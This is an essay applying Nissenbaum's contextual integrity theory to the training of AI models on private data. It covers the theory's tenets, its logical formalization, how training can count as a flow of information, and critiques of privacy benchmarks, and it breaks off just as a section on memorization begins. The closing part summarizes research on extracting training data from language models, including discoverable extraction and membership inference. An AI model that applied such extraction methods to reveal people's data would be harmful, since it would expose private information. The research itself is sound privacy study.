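# Contextual integrity and the use of private data in AI training

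## Model training and the theory of contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004 and has developed since. Under this theory, people have privacy when information about them moves in ways that suit the social setting it comes from, as when a doctor passes a diagnosis to a specialist. Nissenbaum had surveillance cameras, online records and consumer profiling in mind. Researchers now apply the theory to AI models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes.

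A patient types a message describing an illness, including the symptoms, the diagnosis and the drug that has stopped working. May a developer train a model on this message? One common answer depends on whether the patient consented. Another depends on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation reveals. Under contextual integrity, the answer depends on where the patient sent the message, who received it and what the rules of that setting allow to happen next. The theory has few academic opponents. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* cites a review that found that the scientists who discuss the theory understand it unevenly, but found none who disagreed with it.

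### What training does

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The output depends on the model's weights, which are often many billions of numbers. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training starts with a data set of text that the developer has gathered, cleaned and cut into pieces. Software runs each piece through the model and compares the model's predictions with the words that followed. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next word, which is close to zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is tiny. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces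 the error. A weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small step size. Over trillions of words, these corrections produce a model that can write, translate and answer questions.

If the patient's message is in the data set, the model might have to predict the name of the drug, and the error on that word shifts the weights slightly. The finished model is a large collection of numbers, shaped by the message and the rest of the training data, and contains no file with the message in it.

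Developers train models in stages. Pre-training uses the largest datasets, mostly web pages, books and code, and gives the model its general command of language. Later training uses smaller, more selective datasets, such as answers written by contractors, users' conversations with an earlier version, or a company's own records when the model is meant to do that company's work. A patient's message can enter pre-training from a public forum that a crawler copied, or later training from the logs of a chat service.

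When a patient asks a chatbot about symptoms, the model computes an answer from the message, but its weights don't change. They also stay the same when a model looks up a document in a hospital's files to answer a question. The patient's message changes the weights only if a developer later adds it to a training set.

### Secrecy, control and privacy in public

Most older accounts treated privacy as a form of secrecy or control. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* collects several of them for a university course. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described an individual's right to decide how far thoughts, sentiments and emotions "shall be communicated to others". Charles Fried defined privacy as the control we have over information about ourselves, and Ruth Gavison defined it as a limit on other people's access to an individual.

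*Privacy in Context*, a set of course slides on Nissenbaum's work (Radics, 2009), lists three principles that guided American privacy law: restraining intrusive government agents, restricting access to sensitive information, and keeping intruders out of private spaces such as the home. A private company that films a street or compiles shopping records can avoid all three, because it is not the government, each fact it collects is innocuous, and it enters nobody's house. Courts also protect a person who expects privacy if society finds the expectation reasonable, but that test fails people in public because, on the usual view, they gave up their privacy by going out.

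Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that the leading theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about public surveillance, a puzzle she had worked on since 1997 and called "privacy in public". Other shoppers can see what is in a person's cart, but it does not seem to follow that a data broker may record the contents of every cart in the country. Anyone who sorts information into public and private has trouble explaining why. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) gives the further case of a video camera in a public place. Its defenders point out that any passer-by could have seen the same thing. But passers-by can see each other, while people under a camera cannot see who is watching, and this difference exists even though the place is as public as before.

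Some AI companies still use the defence. In the lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) discusses Clearview, a face-recognition company that collected more than 30 billion photographs from social media and other websites. Clearview's privacy policy describes the photographs as publicly available.

Defining privacy as secrecy has a different weakness. Every useful disclosure then reduces privacy, so privacy must be weighed against health, security and convenience each time. Nissenbaum thinks this puts privacy's moral standing at risk. On her account, a patient who tells a doctor about a symptom loses no privacy, even though the symptom is no longer secret.

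Defining privacy as control comes closer, but it covers only one of the things people care about. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of Facebook users, people objected partly to the lack of consent, but Nissenbaum observes that they were also angry about who had received the data. Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, argues that the right to privacy is "a right to appropriate flow of personal information" rather than a right to secrecy or control (quoted in section 6.6.3, *Privacy*, of the social-research textbook *Bit by Bit*).

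### The four tenets

Nissenbaum's 2019 article restates the theory as four theses. Later writers, among them Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, call them tenets:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. Appropriate flows conform with contextual informational norms, or privacy norms for short.
3. Five parameters define a privacy norm: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle.
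4. The ethical legitimacy of a privacy norm depends on the interests of the people it affects, on ethical and political values, and on the functions, purposes and values of the context.

Each tenet builds on the one before, but a reader can accept the earlier tenets without the later ones. For example, one could agree that privacy is appropriate flow and still think that Nissenbaum has the wrong list of parameters. She chose the word "flow" because it is neutral, whereas "share" and "collect" carry assumptions about who acts and why. Those assumptions must be stated explicitly when applying the theory.

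A context is a sphere of social life, such as health care, education, politics or the family. It has characteristic roles (physician, patient), activities (examinations, treatment) and kinds of information (symptoms, diagnoses), as well as purposes and values. Nissenbaum admits that her earlier work gave purposes too little emphasis and now says that they "define the very essence" of a context. People who share a context may disagree about its purposes, for instance over whether health care should put prevention ahead of cure.

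The everyday sense of "context" is much looser, and companies have an interest in keeping it that way. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed a privacy bill of rights that included "respect for context". Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, found that companies and trade groups commenting on the proposal used "context" to mean a technical platform, an industry sector or a business model. She objected that if the business model is the context, a company sets the standard for its own conduct, because customers are then supposed to expect whatever the business needs. Companies face an outside limit only if "context" means a social sphere.

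Norms are the rules of such a sphere. They may be explicit or tacit, some have the force of law, and they vary between cultures and over time. They can forbid, permit or require a flow of information. Nissenbaum (2016), in *At the Intersection of Ethics and Technology*, gives examples from the United States. A job interviewer may not ask about a candidate's religion. A priest may not repeat a confession to anyone. A citizen must tell the tax authority what they earn, and the authority must keep it confidential except where the law provides otherwise. The 2004 version of the theory had separate norms for what information is appropriate to reveal in a setting and for how it may be passed on, but the five parameters now cover both.

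Three of the parameters are people or organizations: the subject of the information, its sender and its recipient. The theory identifies them by role, such as "a physician" or "an employer", rather than by name. The information type is also a category that is meaningful in the context, such as a grade or a prescription. The transmission principle, which Nissenbaum compares to a sluicegate, is the condition under which the information moves. For example, when a mortgage applicant signs a waiver letting the bank see their credit report, the applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the report is the information type, and the signed waiver supplies the transmission principle. Consent is one of many transmission principles, which also include "in confidence", "with a warrant", "as the law requires", "bought" and "sold".

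Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters. A question such as "Is it acceptable to share health data?" has no answer until the remaining parameters are filled in, and two people may answer it differently only because they are imagining different recipients. She allows a parameter to go unstated when the setting makes its value obvious. In a hospital, for example, the subject is nearly always a patient.

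Helen Nissenbaum's list of parameters may still be incomplete. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with her on formalizing the theory, has urged her to add one for use, because American health and finance rules often depend on what the recipient does with the information. By 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded" because of corporate takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data that the seller could never have sent it directly. A developer that trains on messages it already holds raises a similar problem, since the data may never leave the company.

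### The norms in logical form

In 2006 Nissenbaum and three computer scientists, Datta among them, turned part of the theory into a form that software can check. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, used temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a way to express "always", "at some earlier time" and "at some later time". Their model consists of agents who hold roles and send each other messages. A message contains facts, each of which pairs a person with an attribute, such as Alice with her diagnosis. When Bob receives the message, its contents join what Bob knows, and he may work out further facts from them. A sequence of such steps is a trace. A trace respects the norms of a context c if the following formula is true of it:

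□ ∀ p₁, p₂, q, m, t : [ incontext(p₁, c) ∧ send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t) ] → [ (φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φⱼ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₖ⁻) ]

In plain words, whenever someone (p₁) acting in the context sends someone else (p₂) a message (m) containing information of type t about a person (q), sending it satisfies at least one of the context's positive norms (φ⁺) and all of its negative norms (φ⁻).

A positive norm is a permission that a message satisfies when the sender, recipient and subject have the roles the norm names, the information is of the type it names, and its transmission principle holds. A negative norm is a restriction that requires its transmission principle to hold if the roles and information type match, so a message that involves other roles or other types of information satisfies it automatically.

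*Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, a later article by Datta, Blocki and colleagues from the same line of research, takes examples of positive and negative norms from HIPAA, the American law on health records. One clause is a positive norm because it lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. Another is a negative norm because it requires the patient's authorization for almost any disclosure of psychotherapy notes. A hospital that sends such notes to an outside clinic for treatment, without authorization, satisfies the positive norm but violates the negative one.

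The temporal part is needed because many privacy rules depend on what happened earlier or must happen later. An American bank may give a customer's private details to an unaffiliated company only if it has first offered the customer a chance to refuse. A hospital may list a comatose patient in its directory without asking, but must offer the patient the choice once it is practical to do so.

A computer can enforce only some of these norms. The 2006 system could specify norms in a rich logic but enforce them only in a simpler one, according to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016). Its successors could express every disclosure clause of HIPAA's privacy rule and of the main American law on financial privacy, but Datta and colleagues found conditions that no program could evaluate. For example, a log can show that a hospital sent a record to a clinic at noon,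 but not that the purpose was treatment or that a doctor truly suspected a crime. Their logic therefore has three truth values (true, false and unknown). Their auditing program checks whatever the logs can settle and leaves the rest of the policy to a person.

Barth and colleagues formalized only "some aspects" of contextual integrity, and their formula takes the norms as given. It can show that a message broke a rule, but even with better software it could not show whether the rule should be followed, which is a question for the fourth tenet.

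### The decision procedure

*Contextual Integrity*, an online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, breaks the theory's method for judging a practice into five steps. An evaluator first identifies the social context, then describes the flow using the five parameters, identifies the norms that govern such flows, and compares the flow with those norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it departs from a norm, it is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity, meaning that the evaluator presumes it wrong but has not yet condemned it. If no norm covers the flow, the glossary calls the gap a lacuna. After a departure or a lacuna, the evaluator takes the fifth step, a moral assessment.

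The sources disagree about how to treat lacunas, the cases no norm addresses, and this matters a good deal for new technology. Under the 2006 formula, a message that no positive norm permits is a violation. Nissenbaum's 2019 article counts a flow as appropriate if it conforms to the norms "or at least do[es] not contravene" them, which would make flows that no norm addresses appropriate. The glossary falls between the two, requiring someone to consider whether such a flow is appropriate. That seems the most sensible of the three approaches for a practice as recent as model training, though it leaves most of the decision to the moral assessment.

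The assessment has three layers. An evaluator first considers interests, asking who gains, who loses and who acquires power over whom. The evaluator then considers general moral and political values, including fairness, autonomy, democracy and freedom of speech. The third layer, which is unique to contextual integrity, concerns how the information flow affects the purposes of its context. Nissenbaum believes this layer can settle conflicts between values. Freedom may outweigh security in one context but not in another, depending on what each context is for. Her example is the secret ballot, which protects individual voters from intimidation but also serves democracy, because an election is supposed to record citizens' independent preferences.

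Nissenbaum gives entrenched norms the benefit of the doubt throughout because a long-standing norm probably reflects a compromise among many interests, worked out over time. She acknowledges the objection that norms often become entrenched because they suit the powerful, and she hopes that the three-layered assessment will expose the bad ones. She also accepts that many new information flows improve on old habits that resulted more from the limits of earlier technology than from anyone's judgment. Critics doubt that a method that starts by favoring existing norms can produce a clear verdict on something new.

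### A diagnosis, a specialist and an employer

Suppose a doctor diagnoses a patient with epilepsy and sends the diagnosis to a neurologist. Later the doctor sends the same diagnosis to the patient's employer.

| Parameter | Sent to the neurologist | Sent to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Sender | The patient's doctor | The patient's doctor |
| Recipient | A specialist who will treat the patient | The company the patient works for |
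| Information type | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, on referral | Without the patient's knowledge |

The information is equally sensitive in both columns. One disclosure is routine and the other alarming because the recipient and the transmission principle differ.

The referral conforms to the norms of health care, where doctors may share a diagnosis in confidence with colleagues who are treating the same patient, so the analysis stops there. It would also satisfy a sample policy that Datta and colleagues write in their logic. Under that policy, a hospital or doctor's office may send health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented beforehand.

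The message to the employer meets neither condition of that policy. It also breaks the much older norm of medical confidentiality, so it is a prima facie violation and needs the full assessment. The patient could lose a job or a promotion and suffer embarrassment. The employer has an interest in hiring people whose health prospects are good, and an analyst who looked only at interests would have to weigh the two sides against each other. The employer's case is weaker on general values, because the message gives it power over someone who does not know that the employer has the information, and it may use that power to discriminate.

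The purposes of health care then count heavily against the disclosure. Nissenbaum reasons that patients who fear that their medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or stay away altogether. They become sicker, and so do others if the disease is infectious. The disclosure harms more than the patient whose diagnosis the doctor revealed, because everyone who hears of the case has a reason to be less frank. The assessment therefore supports the old norm, and the disclosure is wrong. Andrew Mellon, the US Treasury secretary, made much the same argument about tax returns in 1925. He held that people report their income truthfully, as if "confiding in one's lawyer", because the information stops with the government.

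Changing the parameters can change whether a flow is appropriate. If the patient asks for a note that certifies two weeks' unfitness for work without naming the illness, the employer receives a different type of information under a different transmission principle, and nobody objects. If the disease is contagious and the recipient is a public health office, the doctor may have to report it even against the patient's wishes. This flow serves the purposes of health care because the office can use such reports to trace the source and contain the spread. Under a theory that defines privacy as control over information, the report would be a loss of privacy excused by the public good, whereas Nissenbaum would consider it an appropriate flow that involves no loss of privacy.

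### Why law and norm can differ

Laws are evidence of contextual norms, and HIPAA matches much of the doctor example. Researchers who analysed the American rules on health and financial information found all five parameters in them, which suggests that lawmakers who need precision end up specifying the same things that Nissenbaum does. But consulting the statute is not a substitute for examining the norms, which, as *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) puts it, "may or may not be rendered as explicit rules or embedded in law".

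Laws and privacy norms don't always match. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Laws also tend to impose duties on particular institutions. HIPAA's disclosure rules apply to "covered entities" such as hospitals and insurers. They don't protect a patient who tells a friend about their epilepsy if the friend gossips, although the norm against betraying a friend's confidence is as firm as most statutes. A legislature can also permit or even order flows of information that a community's moral norms condemn, and norms can differ between communities that live under the same law.

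Researchers who test language models often overlook this. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine works that used contextual integrity to study privacy in language models. Seven specified all five parameters, but in the reviewers' judgment, none of the nine tested models against actual privacy norms. The works used substitutes such as statutes, survey respondents' preferences, and general instructions to share as little as possible. None mentioned the moral assessment. Later work has continued to use substitutes. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, PrivaCI-Bench, that takes its test cases from court decisions and treats the rulings as the right answers.

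Substituting law for norms has a practical excuse, since statutes are written down and norms usually are not. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) gives the difficulty of defining norms as one reason to call contextual integrity "a distant ideal". The substitution does least harm in a field like medicine, where legislators have had decades to write old professional norms into law. It is much riskier when a developer wants to train on the patient's message, because the absence of a law against a new practice may mean only that legislators have not yet considered it.

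## Describing training as a flow of information

Contextual integrity is a theory for evaluating flows of information, so it applies to training only if training involves one. In the logical version of the theory, a flow is a message from which the recipient learns something new about the subject. Training does not clearly fit this definition, because a training run only adjusts weights on the developer's own computers, and no single weight represents a fact such as a patient having epilepsy.

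*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) lists a related gap among the theory's major limitations. It cites Nissenbaum's own explanation that the theory covers only data with a plain meaning, such as a person's age, and leaves out finer-grained data and facts that someone could infer. Read strictly, this would exclude a model's weights from the theory. Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, read "flow" much more broadly, to include "internal model states" that shape how a system behaves. Their reading allows the theory to cover training. But if any change of state inside a computer is a flow, then sorting a spreadsheet is one too, and the theory loses its connection with one party telling another something.

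An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute because "training" loosely refers to several events, some of which are information flows by anyone's definition.

### Three events

Suppose the patient posts the message on a support forum for people with epilepsy. A crawler copies the forum, and a developer receives the text. The developer's software computes a model's weights from the text. Months later the model answers questions from strangers, and an answer may contain something from the message.

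| Parameter | The developer obtains the message | Software computes weights from it | The model answers strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The patient, and anyone else the message mentions | The same people | The same people, if the answer concerns them |
| Sender | The patient or the forum's operator | Nobody, or the developer | The developer, through the model |
| Recipient | The developer | Nobody new, or the model | Anyone who can query the model |
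| Information type | Symptoms, diagnosis, medication | Statistical traces of the message | Whatever the model reproduces or reveals |
| Transmission principle | Copied without asking | The developer's own policy | On request, under the terms of service |

Obtaining the message is an ordinary flow of information. Nissenbaum's list of transmission principles includes stealing and surreptitious taking, so even collection by a crawler without permission has a transmission principle. An evaluator can compare this flow with the forum's norms without knowing anything about neural networks.

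If the model reveals the patient's information when it answers strangers, that is an ordinary flow too. Whether this can happen depends on whether anyone can extract the information from the weights. Models sometimes reproduce their training text, so a developer can't assume that extraction is impossible.

The computation in between is harder to describe, and it matters most when the developer already has the data. If the patient typed the message into a chatbot instead of a forum, the patient sent it to the developer on purpose. An evaluator who looked only for new senders and recipients would find nothing to examine until the model answered someone else.

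### Who receives the message?

One answer is that the developer, as a company, receives the information. This assumes that an organization receives what its systems take in, whether or not an employee looks at it. In support, Chopra (2012) argues in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations* that acquiring knowledge of someone's affairs "by human or automated means" crosses an important threshold for privacy. EU law goes further and applies to the mere processing of personal data. If the developer is the recipient, a technology company has obtained a patient's message, and people already have views about which companies may do that. This answer also identifies a party that can be held responsible. However, it treats a company that stores the message in an archive the same as one that builds a public chatbot with it, since both have received the same thing.

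Developers can object that nobody on their staff reads the training data. MacNish defends a philosophical version of this claim in *Mass Surveillance*, arguing that automated mass surveillance involves no significant loss of privacy. The argument requires that people lose privacy only when another agent actually accesses information about them, and that a machine is not such an agent. A blog post, *What does privacy mean now*, describes a US official using a similar idea. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2013 that the National Security Agency did not collect data on millions of Americans. After Edward Snowden revealed that it did, Clapper cited a 1982 Defense Department manual under which data counts as "collected" only when a human analyst reads it.

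Contextual integrity gives no reason to accept the first premise. A doctor who mails a diagnosis to a patient's employer has sent it to the wrong recipient, even if no one opens the envelope. MacNish could reply that the patient has lost nothing until someone opens it, and it is true that a patient has more to fear from a curious employee than from a program's calculations. But the comparison with surveillance fails because a scanner that checks an email and discards it leaves the information where it was, whereas a developer trains a model to carry what is in the text into a product that other people use. Even if no one reads the text during training, users may later read information from it in the model's answers.

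A second candidate for the recipient is the model itself. It takes in the message, and its later behavior depends on it, much as a colleague's might. But the theory identifies recipients by their roles, and a half-trained model has none. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025), an account of a symposium on contextual integrity, describes a need to extend the theory to non-human "agents" such as language models. The question was still open a year later, when *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) recorded it again in a discussion of software that monitors schoolchildren.

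Treating the model as the recipient is the weakest of the three answers. No existing norm covers models, so every training run would have to be judged by the moral assessment alone. This answer also draws attention away from the company. At the 2026 symposium, a panel that included Nissenbaum discussed how the word "agent" can obscure who is acting and where data is going, and can mask corporate control. They were talking about AI systems that carry out tasks for users, but the warning applies equally to a model in training.

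The remaining candidate for the recipient is everyone who may query the model. This view assumes that the weights hold information someone could recover, and that a disclosure reaches everyone who could obtain the information, even those who never try. Training a public chatbot on a message would then amount to publishing it, while a hospital that trains a model for its own doctors would disclose far less, even with the same text and software. Whether the training is acceptable would depend on who gets access, which a developer may change long after training. The second assumption is too strong as it stands, though, because it treats a remote chance that a stranger will extract a sentence as equivalent to printing the sentence in a newspaper. An evaluator needs to know how likely extraction is, and for whom.

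Separating the events leaves little need to choose a single recipient. The developer receives the message when it obtains the text, and the public may receive part of it when the model answers. Both flows need to be appropriate. Neither includes the training computation, during which nobody new receives anything, though the patient may still feel that something has changed.

### Purpose as a sixth parameter

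The change is in how the data is used. Contextual integrity normally handles use in two places. A limit on use can be part of the transmission principle, as when a patient shares a record "for treatment only". Otherwise, the framework considers purposes later, in the moral assessment, where Nissenbaum still placed them in the 2025 lecture.

Roemmich and colleagues propose adding the purpose of each flow as a sixth parameter that evaluators must always specify. In their example, a company's employees use an AI assistant to summarize meetings and draft emails. The company keeps the resulting records and numerical representations, which a small group can access for security monitoring. Later, the same group uses this data to infer employees' skills, match them to roles and estimate their productivity. The subjects and recipients are the same, and the information type and transmission principle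 appear unchanged. An evaluator using only five parameters could therefore miss the change, which having to write down the purpose would reveal.

Roemmich and colleagues give a simpler case in slides for a 2026 engineering conference. A customer rates a delivery, and the rating goes to the delivery company. Customers expect the company to use it to evaluate the service. If the company uses the rating to evaluate the worker, the flow belongs to the labor market as much as to the market for deliveries, and it becomes unclear which transmission principle applies. Roemmich and colleagues suggest adding notice and consent, and letting workers see and contest the result.

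The patient's chatbot message fits this pattern. Before and after the developer decides to train on it, the patient is the subject and sender, the developer is the recipient, and the message contains the same symptoms. The purpose changes from answering a question about a drug to building a product. With a sixth parameter, an evaluator can recognize that the computation departs from the original practice without deciding whether a change in the weights is a flow.

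A transmission principle such as "only to answer my question" could do the same job as the parameter, but evaluators may leave such a limit unstated, and Roemmich and colleagues want to require them to state it. A more serious worry is that companies will write their own purposes, and a purpose like "to improve our services" covers almost anything. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe raised this problem at the 2026 symposium, noting that organizations can define a purpose to justify collecting more than users would expect. European data protection law already requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts incompatible later uses, but *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) warns that this legal idea of purpose does not map perfectly onto the theory's account of actors, information types and transmission principles.

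Roemmich and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by requiring the purpose of a flow to serve the aims of its context. They also add a minimum standard for all contexts, taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a dignified life requires, such as bodily health and practical reason. A practice that pushes people below that minimum is wrong regardless of the company's declared purpose or the local norms.

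### A model without a context

Adding purpose as a sixth parameter helps only if someone can specify the purpose. According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, developers built each system for a particular application before general-purpose models existed. The context was therefore fixed at deployment, and developers could choose suitable safeguards. A single chatbot now corrects grammar for one user and gives medical or legal guidance to another, so its developer can truthfully say only that the purpose of training is to make the model good at many things.

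Contextual integrity is hard to apply to training for two reasons. Its decision procedure starts by identifying the social context, but a general-purpose model has no context of its own. The model's later uses are also unknown when the developer takes the data, so nobody can fully describe the eventual flows. Roemmich and colleagues imagine that a customer trying to get a problem solved has an angry exchange with a support chatbot, and that the exchange ends up influencing models that rank job candidates or choose advertisements to exploit people's emotional tendencies.

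Medicine has the same difficulty, even though its contexts are unusually clear. At the 2026 symposium, Jiunn-Tyng Yeh, Margot Hanley and Yan Shvartzshnaider discussed a model trained on sensor data from sleepers. It can help diagnose sleep disorders, which is probably close to the use the sleepers expected. But such models can support many other tasks, and the presenters raised the possibility that insurers could use the outputs to help assess risk.

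Researchers may not be good at foreseeing such uses. In another presentation that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarize, Zihao Huang and Quinn Waeiss examined 52 research proposals from an ethics review program at Stanford. Only 19 explicitly discussed privacy, yet 17 of the 23 information flows that Huang and Waeiss identified crossed from one context into another, often through secondary or downstream uses.

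*Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2025) argues against the view that AI needs norms of its own. It says that developers detach their systems from social contexts that already have rules, then treat the absence of rules as a feature of the technology. One of its examples is Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that counsels people in distress by text message. The nonprofit shared users' data with a for-profit spin-off that made AI for customer service. The norms of mental health care already applied to this sharing, so people could see the problem without a new ethics of language models.

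Mussgnug's advice works well for obtaining data, because the norms of the source context apply however general the resulting model is. It is less helpful for the model's later uses, because those norms developed without such uses in mind. Contextual integrity presumes in favor of entrenched norms, so the developer should have to justify these uses. A developer that cannot say what a model will be used for cannot show that the uses will suit the context the data came from, and this uncertainty should count against it.

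### Text meant for the public

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, draw a stricter conclusion from similar worries. Their argument has five premises:

1. **A model preserves privacy only if it reveals private information in the right contexts and to the right people.** This is contextual integrity applied to a model's outputs.
2. **Secrets in language have no clean borders.** Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's question still gives her away. If the developer deletes the whole conversation, Bob's messages to Charlie remain.
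3. **The group that shares a secret has no maximum size.** More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publishing. A developer therefore can't assume that information is harmless because many people have written about it.
4. **Neither filtering software nor the model can reliably judge the context.** The facts that settle whether a remark is private, such as how two people know each other, are often missing from the text.
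5. **Text that the public can reach is not always text meant for the public.** Some of it is leaked email, or posts by people who wanted to expose someone else. One programmer put a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact information, and researchers later extracted them from a language model.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for public use. They would make one exception, for a model that someone fine-tunes on their own private data and nobody else uses.

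The second and third premises are hard to dispute, and they explain why deleting names and numbers does so little to protect privacy in ordinary conversation. The fourth is partly outdated, since models interpret text far better than they did in 2022. But they still can't recover facts that the text leaves out. For example, no reader, human or machine, can tell from Bob's message alone whether Alice had asked him to let Charlie know.

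The main objection is that the argument starts from a theory meant to replace the distinction between public and private, yet its conclusion sorts text by that distinction. Nissenbaum calls the distinction reductive, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu list it among the misuses of contextual integrity. The resulting rule can permit too much. Someone who publishes a memoir about a sister's epilepsy intends the text for the public, but the sister may not. By the second premise, a person's secret can appear in text that someone else wrote, so the writer's intention doesn't establish that the sister's privacy is safe. The rule also forbids too much. A hospital might train a model on its own notes and let only its own doctors use it, so that the information never left health care. Under contextual integrity, the hospital could at least argue that this use is appropriate, while the rule would exclude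 the notes from the start.

Brown and colleagues could reasonably defend the rule as a precaution for models that anyone can query, since a developer cannot practically examine the norms behind billions of documents. They concede, however, that text intended for the public is hard to separate from the rest. They argue more convincingly against the usual safeguards than for replacing them with this rule.

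### What tests of disclosure measure

Much of the research that applies contextual integrity to language models concerns how they behave in use. In the talk *Subtleties in Applying Contextual Integrity to Language Models*, Duddu counted more than 16 papers in a single year. All nine works that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed departed from the theory's tenets. Besides the use of substitutes for norms, eight of the works replaced the theory's definition of privacy, for instance by equating privacy with preventing leaks of sensitive data. Only one, a benchmark called CI-Bench, kept to the idea of appropriate flow.

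Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found problems with the experiments. A language model may change its judgment of a flow when a researcher rephrases the question or reorders the possible answers, and none of the nine works controlled for either effect. They ask the researchers to stop claiming that the work measures privacy as contextual integrity defines it, though they don't consider it worthless. That seems fair, but their own standard is demanding. They suggest that experts from research, government and industry might have to deliberate before anyone can say what the norms are, which is far more work than building a benchmark.

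Even a benchmark that met this standard would not show whether a model's training was appropriate. All nine works studied how chatbots or agents handle information during use. Later tests, which *Privacy Conductor* surveys, cover assistants with long-term memory and business agents that work from retrieved documents. On the business tasks, larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve the problem. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play both sides of a conversation in which one character held private information and the other wanted it. The characters shared the information with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who were not entitled to it.

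In these experiments, researchers put a secret in the conversation, the memory or the files and watch what the model does with it. They are measuring discretion, which is useful to know about but doesn't depend on where the training data came from. A developer could train a model on stolen medical records and then teach it to refuse every improper request. The model would pass the tests, but the patients could still object to how the developer got their records. A model trained only on encyclopedias could fail the same tests by repeating what a user confided a minute earlier, even though nothing was wrong with its training data.

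## Memorization: when training data comes back out

Training on the patient's message discloses it to strangers only if they can extract it from the model. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to repeat parts of its training data word for word, including people's contact details. Milad Nasr and colleagues later recovered training text from ChatGPT, a commercial product with safeguards. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) credits these two groups with establishing that extraction is possible. The open questions are how often it happens and whose data comes out.

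### What counts as memorization

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, say that a model has memorized a passage if someone can reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is a narrower term for getting the model to reproduce the passage in its output. Extracting a long, unusual passage proves that the model memorized it, because the text could not have come from anywhere else. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model didn't memorize the passage, since a different prompt might have worked.

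Researchers try to extract training data in two main ways. They may give a model general prompts and check whether any training data appears in the replies, or they may give it the start of a passage known to be in the training data and see whether it continues the passage exactly. The second test, called discoverable extraction, finds more memorized text, but it assumes that the person asking already has part of the passage.

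The usual version takes 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) and splits them in half. Cooper and colleagues compute the probability p that the model produces the exact second half:

p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count anything above 0.1% as extraction. To check that threshold, they ran the same test on a novel published after the models' training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage fell short of the threshold by a factor of at least a trillion.

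Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. It relies on models tending to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they weren't trained on. A successful attack doesn't reveal the record's contents, and the attacker usually needs to have a copy of the record already.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model may output a string it never stored. A model that can multiply may give the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen it. They therefore measure memorization in bits and subtract whatever general knowledge explains:

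unintended memorization of x = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here θ is a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, θ̂ is the trained model, and H is the length of the shortest description of x using the given models. If the patient's message takes 500 bits to describe with the reference model alone and 450 with both models, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it.

When Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which leave nothing general to learn, the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter (roughly, per weight). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with random labels that gave about 0.8, so the figure varies between experiments. Even at 3.6 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold only 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, so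 it can't have memorized more than a tiny fraction of its data. This limit offers the patient little reassurance, because 3.6 gigabytes is still enough for millions of short messages.

### Repetition, size and rarity

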